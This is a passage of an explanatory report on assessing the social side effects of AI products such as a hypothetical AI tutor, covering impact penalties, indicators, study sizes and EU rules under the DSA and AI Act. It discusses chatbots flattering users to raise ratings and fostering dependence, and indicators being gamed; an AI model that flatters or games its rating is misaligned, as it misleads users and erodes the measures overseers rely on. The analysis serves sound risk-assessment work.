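In each of these methods the system judges one action at a time, but many social effects come from a large number of actions. Suppose each flattering answer makes shared knowledge slightly less reliable and so takes a billionth of a point from each of a billion people, for a total loss of 1 point. A penalty based only on the loss to the person in the conversation would be a billionth of a point, far less than the 0.01 points that flattery might add to the rating. After a billion such answers, the system would have gained 10 million points in ratings, while people would have lost a billion points.

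Counting everyone would correct this sum, but it would not catch a harm with a threshold, such as the point at which people stop making an effort to learn. One more answer rarely makes a difference compared with staying silent if a billion other answers stay the same. To detect such a harm, an assessor would have to compare everyone using the system with nobody using it, which requires a model of a population. It makes more sense to apply this kind of penalty to each new version of the tutor before release than to each of its answers.

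Quantilizers have the same weakness. An answer that does 0.001 units of harm when one human tutor gives it to one pupil may do far more when a million pupils receive it on the same evening. So the average harm from human tutors' answers is not a safe starting figure for the harm of making everyone's essays alike.

The states that these systems observe also leave out beliefs and norms. In a grid world, the state consists of the positions of the robot, the box and the vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) compares ten approaches to side effects, six of which require the agent to be able to observe the effect. An AI tutor has access to a pupil's messages but not to the classmate whom the pupil no longer asks for help.

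Another problem with attainable utility preservation is that it protects the agent's own abilities and not other people's, as *Be Considerate* (2021) explains. A pupil could lose the ability to work alone without any change in what the tutor can do. The reward that Klassen and colleagues designed to account for human knowledge is better suited to preventing this kind of loss.

Adding beliefs to the state would create another problem, because a tutor is supposed to change beliefs. Krakovna and colleagues let an agent break eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. That works only if the objective rewards the intended change, and a star rating does not show whether a student learned fractions or absorbed a one-sided account of history.

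The baseline also shifts, because pupils' slang, teachers' methods and national politics would change even without the tutor. A fixed baseline would therefore penalise changes the tutor did not cause, but one updated at every step would miss a slow growth in dependence on the tutor.

Companies can apply the same idea more modestly. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, designers set a "slack", the most performance they will give up to reduce side effects. A tutoring company could accept average ratings up to 3% below the maximum and use that slack to have the tutor give more hints and fewer finished answers. The company would not need to measure friendship on the same scale as ratings, but it would need some feedback about which changes help.

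### Tests on current systems

Overman and Bayati (2026) report the closest recent test of an impact penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In a text adventure game, they penalised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for choosing actions that smaller models scored very differently from a cautious alternative. Ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, with almost no change in the game reward. But the game's creators had labelled 13 kinds of violation in advance, so the result does not show that the penalty would catch a harm nobody had named. Nobody appears to have published a test of quantilizers or relative reachability on the language models of 2025 or 2026.

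Other recent work on side effects concerns agents that operate computers. The harms in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) include deleted files and loosened permissions, and *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests how agents clean up after problems such as exposed personal data. These harms are easier to check than changes in how people treat each other.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has a more transferable idea. It recommends separately checking everything an agent did, because people often cannot anticipate unrequested actions, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart. A tutoring company could have reviewers read whole sessions and mark anything that neither the pupil nor the school had asked for. They might notice a tutor discouraging a pupil from asking a friend, but not that a million sessions each recommended the same example for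 an essay.

### The case against caution

Under milder forms of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, includes a version for environmental harm. Stricter forms forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict version leads to paralysis, because regulation and inaction also carry risks.

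The payoff table at the start of this section favours caution because it gives no release a payoff of 0 in every case. But pupils who cannot afford a human tutor may fall behind without an AI one, or turn to a worse chatbot. Suppose that in a fourth case going without the tutor does severe harm, and the payoffs are 10 for full release, −5 for staged release and −40 for no release. A rule against any option that could lose 5 points or more now forbids all three. The largest regrets become 40, 15 and 50, so staged release is still the choice, but no release drops from second best to worst.

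Delay can also have effects that nobody has listed. An assessor who gives unlisted effects a probability of 0.2 has not said whether they are good or bad, or whether they would come from the tutor or from its absence. One reason to worry more about release is that a company can usually release a product later but may be unable to undo its effects. But a tutor released after a sixteen-year-old's exams comes too late to help her prepare for them.

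Caution lowered the agent's reward in Overman and Bayati's game. An agent that always took the action with the fewest violations earned an average reward of 35, compared with 54 for an unrestricted agent. A stricter penalty setting cut violations to 6.2% and reduced the reward to 39.5.

An assessor can limit the losses from delay by working out in advance how long the information is worth waiting for. In the earlier example, the tutor has a 5% chance of a severe effect, and if it is harmless, each year of delay loses 1 point of value. A perfect test would be worth waiting two years for, but not three.

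## Watching for effects after release and judging the assessment

A staged release teaches a company something only if it measures the right things along the way. Suppose the tutoring company starts with mathematics classes in a few schools, and the assessor is most worried about this pathway:

high ratings for finished answers → pupils ask for help before trying → pupils cannot solve problems alone

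### Choosing indicators

The assessor needs one indicator from near the start of the pathway, one from its end, and one that should not change if the account is right.

| Indicator | Measure | When it should move |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Share of problems on which a pupil asks for help before writing anything | Within weeks |
| Late | Score on a mathematics test without the tutor | After a term or more |
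| Unaffected | Score on a geography test, in schools with no geography tutor | Not at all |

The early indicator leaves time to act, but it can mislead, because a pupil who asks for help sooner may still learn. The late indicator measures what people care about, but a year group may already have learned less by the time it changes. Comparing mathematics scores with geography scores helps to rule out other causes, since a flu outbreak or a bad timetable would lower both, while the tutor should lower only mathematics scores.

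The choice isn't perfect, because a pupil who has lost the habit of trying might give up in geography too. The assessor should therefore write down before release how to interpret each combination of results. If only the early indicator changes, the later link may be wrong or slow. If only the late one changes, something outside this pathway is probably lowering the scores.

### Baselines and thresholds

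Suppose pupils ask for help before trying on 20% of problems in September and 38% in May. In similar schools without the tutor, the share also rises as exams approach, from 20% to 30%. The tutor's effect is then about 8 points rather than 18. The assessor can make this comparison only if both groups of schools were measured before release, because the company cannot collect those figures afterwards.

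The threshold and the response should also be written down before release. For example, if mathematics scores fall by 0.1 standard deviations relative to the comparison schools, the tutor stops giving finished answers until the scores recover. Without such a rule, the people who want to keep the product decide what counts as a bad result after seeing the results. OpenAI had no such rule for flattery when it weighed good test results against a few experts' unease about GPT-4o.

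*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a framework that connects indicators to actions. An alarm goes off if users' reliance on a system passes a set level or rises faster than a set rate. A governance board sets the limits, and the response is the mildest one that brings the system back within them. In a hospital example, people must have a real chance to review, override or contest at least 80% of decisions. The framework is a design with worked examples, so it offers no evidence that 80% is the right threshold or that a hospital would act on the alarm.

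Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that chance to about 3%, but delays every response by a month and misses more real effects.

### What detection costs

To compare two groups of equal size, a study needs roughly

people per group = 16 ÷ d²,

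where d is the effect in standard deviations. The formula gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

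Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A trial with 400 pupils in each group would have only a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and a 6% chance for one of 0.02. A reader who sees "no significant effect" in its report has learned almost nothing about effects that small.

A study that assigns whole classes, to allow for pupils affecting each other, needs still more pupils because classmates are alike. The number rises by a factor of

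1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and an invented ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. Detecting an effect of 0.1 then takes 5,440 pupils per group, or about 218 classes. Testing the same pupils before and after reduces the number again, because much of the difference between pupils was there at the start.

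An effect of 0.02 standard deviations can still matter. Suppose a feed has a hundred million users, 10% of whom score below some worrying level on a scale of well-being, and it lowers everyone's score by that much. If scores follow a bell curve, about 10.35% of users are now below that level. That is about 350,000 more people, none of whom could tell that the feed was responsible.

A large platform can easily find 80,000 users for such a test, but getting them all to answer the survey is harder. If the unhappiest 1% of users with the new feed don't respond, that group's measured average rises by about 0.027 standard deviations, which is enough to hide the whole effect. Surveying a million people would not help if the unhappiest users still didn't respond.

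Sometimes an assessor can measure the links separately. Suppose the tutor raises the habit of asking first by 0.2 standard deviations, and raising that habit by a full standard deviation lowers unaided scores by 0.1 standard deviations. Through this pathway, the tutor lowers scores by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting the first link takes 400 pupils per group and detecting the second takes 1,600, together far fewer than the 40,000 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.02 directly. But the second study works only if researchers can change the habit by a full standard deviation without affecting scores by another route. The product also covers only one pathway, and the tutor may teach pupils things that raise their scores, much as agreeable chatbots turned out to carry useful information.

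### When an indicator becomes a target

Suppose the company sees that pupils are asking for help too early and offers its engineers a bonus for reducing early requests. The engineers make the tutor withhold help until the pupil has typed something. Pupils learn to type "idk", so the indicator improves within a week even though their mathematics does not.

The indicator has become part of the proxy objective and now has the same weakness as the star rating. The unaided test would reveal the problem unless the company had started tuning the tutor on that too. At least one late indicator should therefore be kept out of training and bonuses, and preferably be run by someone outside the company, such as an exam board that changes the questions every year. A growing gap between the early and late indicators is a warning that people or software have learned to game the early one.

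### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks that stem from how their service is designed, how it works and how people use it, including its algorithms. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a law professor's summary, gives the main categories:

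- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The fundamental rights include freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Article 34*. Companies must carry out the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks it covers. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, a requirement that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) explain for elections.

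"Foreseeable" is the important word for an assessor, because it means that a company cannot wait for damage to occur before assessing the risk. The law lists categories of consequence, and companies have to identify the particular effects themselves. But Article 34 sets no indicators, thresholds or sample sizes, and it has no category for culture. A feed that made everyone's writing alike would fall outside it unless the change also harmed something on the list, such as media pluralism.

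Outside auditors check compliance every year, at the company's expense. Companies must also give data to vetted researchers, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had four months to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to the search function, and expect many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising it. One is presumably how far an assessment must cover conversations that involve no web search, such as one in which ChatGPT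 flatters a user who describes a quarrel.

### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models and names four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

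- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Only manipulation is close to the effects on the tutor's list, but the code defines it as strategic distortion of what people believe or do, and pupils' essays can become alike without any strategy.

The code also has a process for finding other risks. The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on past incidents and what it knows about similar models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The code's examples include risks to democratic processes and public mental health, so an assessor could include most of the social effects already discussed.

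But the developer makes that decision, and the Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Flattery does not require a frontier model, so a developer could reasonably argue that a slow loss of trust comes from how many people use chatbots, not from what its newest model can do. The DSA fits such effects better because it covers risks from the use of a service. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* observes that the duties under the two laws do not correspond exactly.

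### How published assessments have fared

Platforms published their first DSA risk assessments in November 2024. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, reviewed what Meta, Google, TikTok and X had written about democracy. They concluded, in the subtitle of their article *Beyond Disinformation* (2025), that such assessments "ignore democracy's real threats". The two advocacy groups they work for, Liberties and EPD, examined the second round a year later and still wanted "measurable structural transparency and evaluative rigour". Both groups campaign on democracy and may set a high standard, but it is reasonable to expect measurement in a risk assessment.

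DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and finds a "sobering picture". It stresses that the system starts with platforms assessing themselves and so depends on what they disclose. Outside researchers have much less information than the other parties, a complaint that AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) made before the first reports appeared.

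The 2026 reports are more specific in places. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines, and that the reports mention generative AI in connection with all kinds of harm. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

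An audit can reach a clear verdict without changing the product. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks, but the company refused again. Scott and Jahangir caution that these documents do not show whether companies are keeping users safe.

### Fines and the TikTok case

By the end of August 2026 the Commission had imposed three DSA fines, worth €870 million in total:

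| Company | Date | Fine | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive, and limits on researchers' access to data |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products, and weak measures against it |

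Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act*. Many of the chargers bought in test purchases for the Commission failed basic safety tests. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) includes Temu's reply that the decision concerns its first assessment, from 2024, and does not reflect its current systems.

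AliExpress's failure is closer to the problem of choosing indicators. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* explains that AliExpress relied on a single number that did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared on the site or returned in slightly different form. AliExpress also did not enforce its penalties for sellers, and neither company had properly assessed how its recommender spread illegal goods. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, according to Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*.

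Laboratories can't test whether a feed causes contempt between neighbours in the way they can test a charger. None of the three fines was for harm to civic discourse or well-being, which is the hardest kind of harm to find evidence for.

The Commission's case against TikTok comes closer. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed creates "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The finding covers both risk assessment and mitigation, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported in *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* that the feed's algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's wish to see less of something.

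The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos, which would change the objective. A senior EU official admitted that the target was the engagement-based business model, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Dropping viewing time would still leave likes, which also lead the algorithm to recommend more of the same. To check whether the change worked, a regulator should count how many similar videos vulnerable users see in a row before and after it.

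TikTok calls several of the Commission's statements fundamentally wrong, and it can still contest the finding. The Commission opened its first case against the company in February 2024 and had not fined it by November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit*. The Commission says in its defence that its decisions have to stand up in court. That is fair, but a teenager who joined TikTok at 13 when the case opened was 15 or 16 by November 2026.

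Outsiders also have trouble checking the regulator. The Commission did not publish its decision against X, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when EU DisinfoLab, a research group, asked why the decision was still unpublished, the Commission cited companies' commercial interests.

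### What AI companies publish

AI companies also publish figures voluntarily, mostly from automated analysis of conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people. The figure helps estimate how many people need a good response, but there is no baseline to compare it with. Many of those people would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and the figure does not show whether talking to it helped or harmed them.

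Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional needs, such as advice on relationships or companionship. It used a tool in which Claude summarises and groups conversations, so that staff do not have to read them. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody outside the company can check the tool's sorting against the conversations.

Experiments are rarer. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and reported it in 2025. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. By the formula above, a trial of that size split into two equal groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or larger.

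Counts of a company's actions are even weaker evidence. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform or only some of them. Either way, the labels are not evidence of what viewers believed.

Under the DSA, vetted outside researchers will be able to request data for studying systemic risks, which could let them test some of these claims about ChatGPT. The fine against X suggests that they may meet resistance. Even with full access to logs, they would still need a baseline from before release and a survey of people who stopped using the product.

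### A checklist for judging an assessment

| Question | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence come from this product and its users? | Temu used general information about online shopping |
| Does it trace what the ranking or training objective rewards? | Temu and AliExpress did not properly assess how their recommenders spread illegal goods |
| Does each indicator measure the effect itself? | AliExpress's single number missed products that came back |
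| Is there a baseline from before release, with a comparison group? | The tutor looked responsible for a rise that exams mostly caused |
| Did someone fix a threshold and an action in advance, and does the company carry the action out? | AliExpress left penalties for sellers unenforced |
| Could the study have detected an effect small enough to matter? | A trial with 400 pupils per group would usually miss an effect of 0.1 |
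| Does at least one indicator stay out of training and bonuses? | Pupils typed "idk" and the early indicator improved |
| Can someone outside the company check the result? | X restricted researchers' access to public data |
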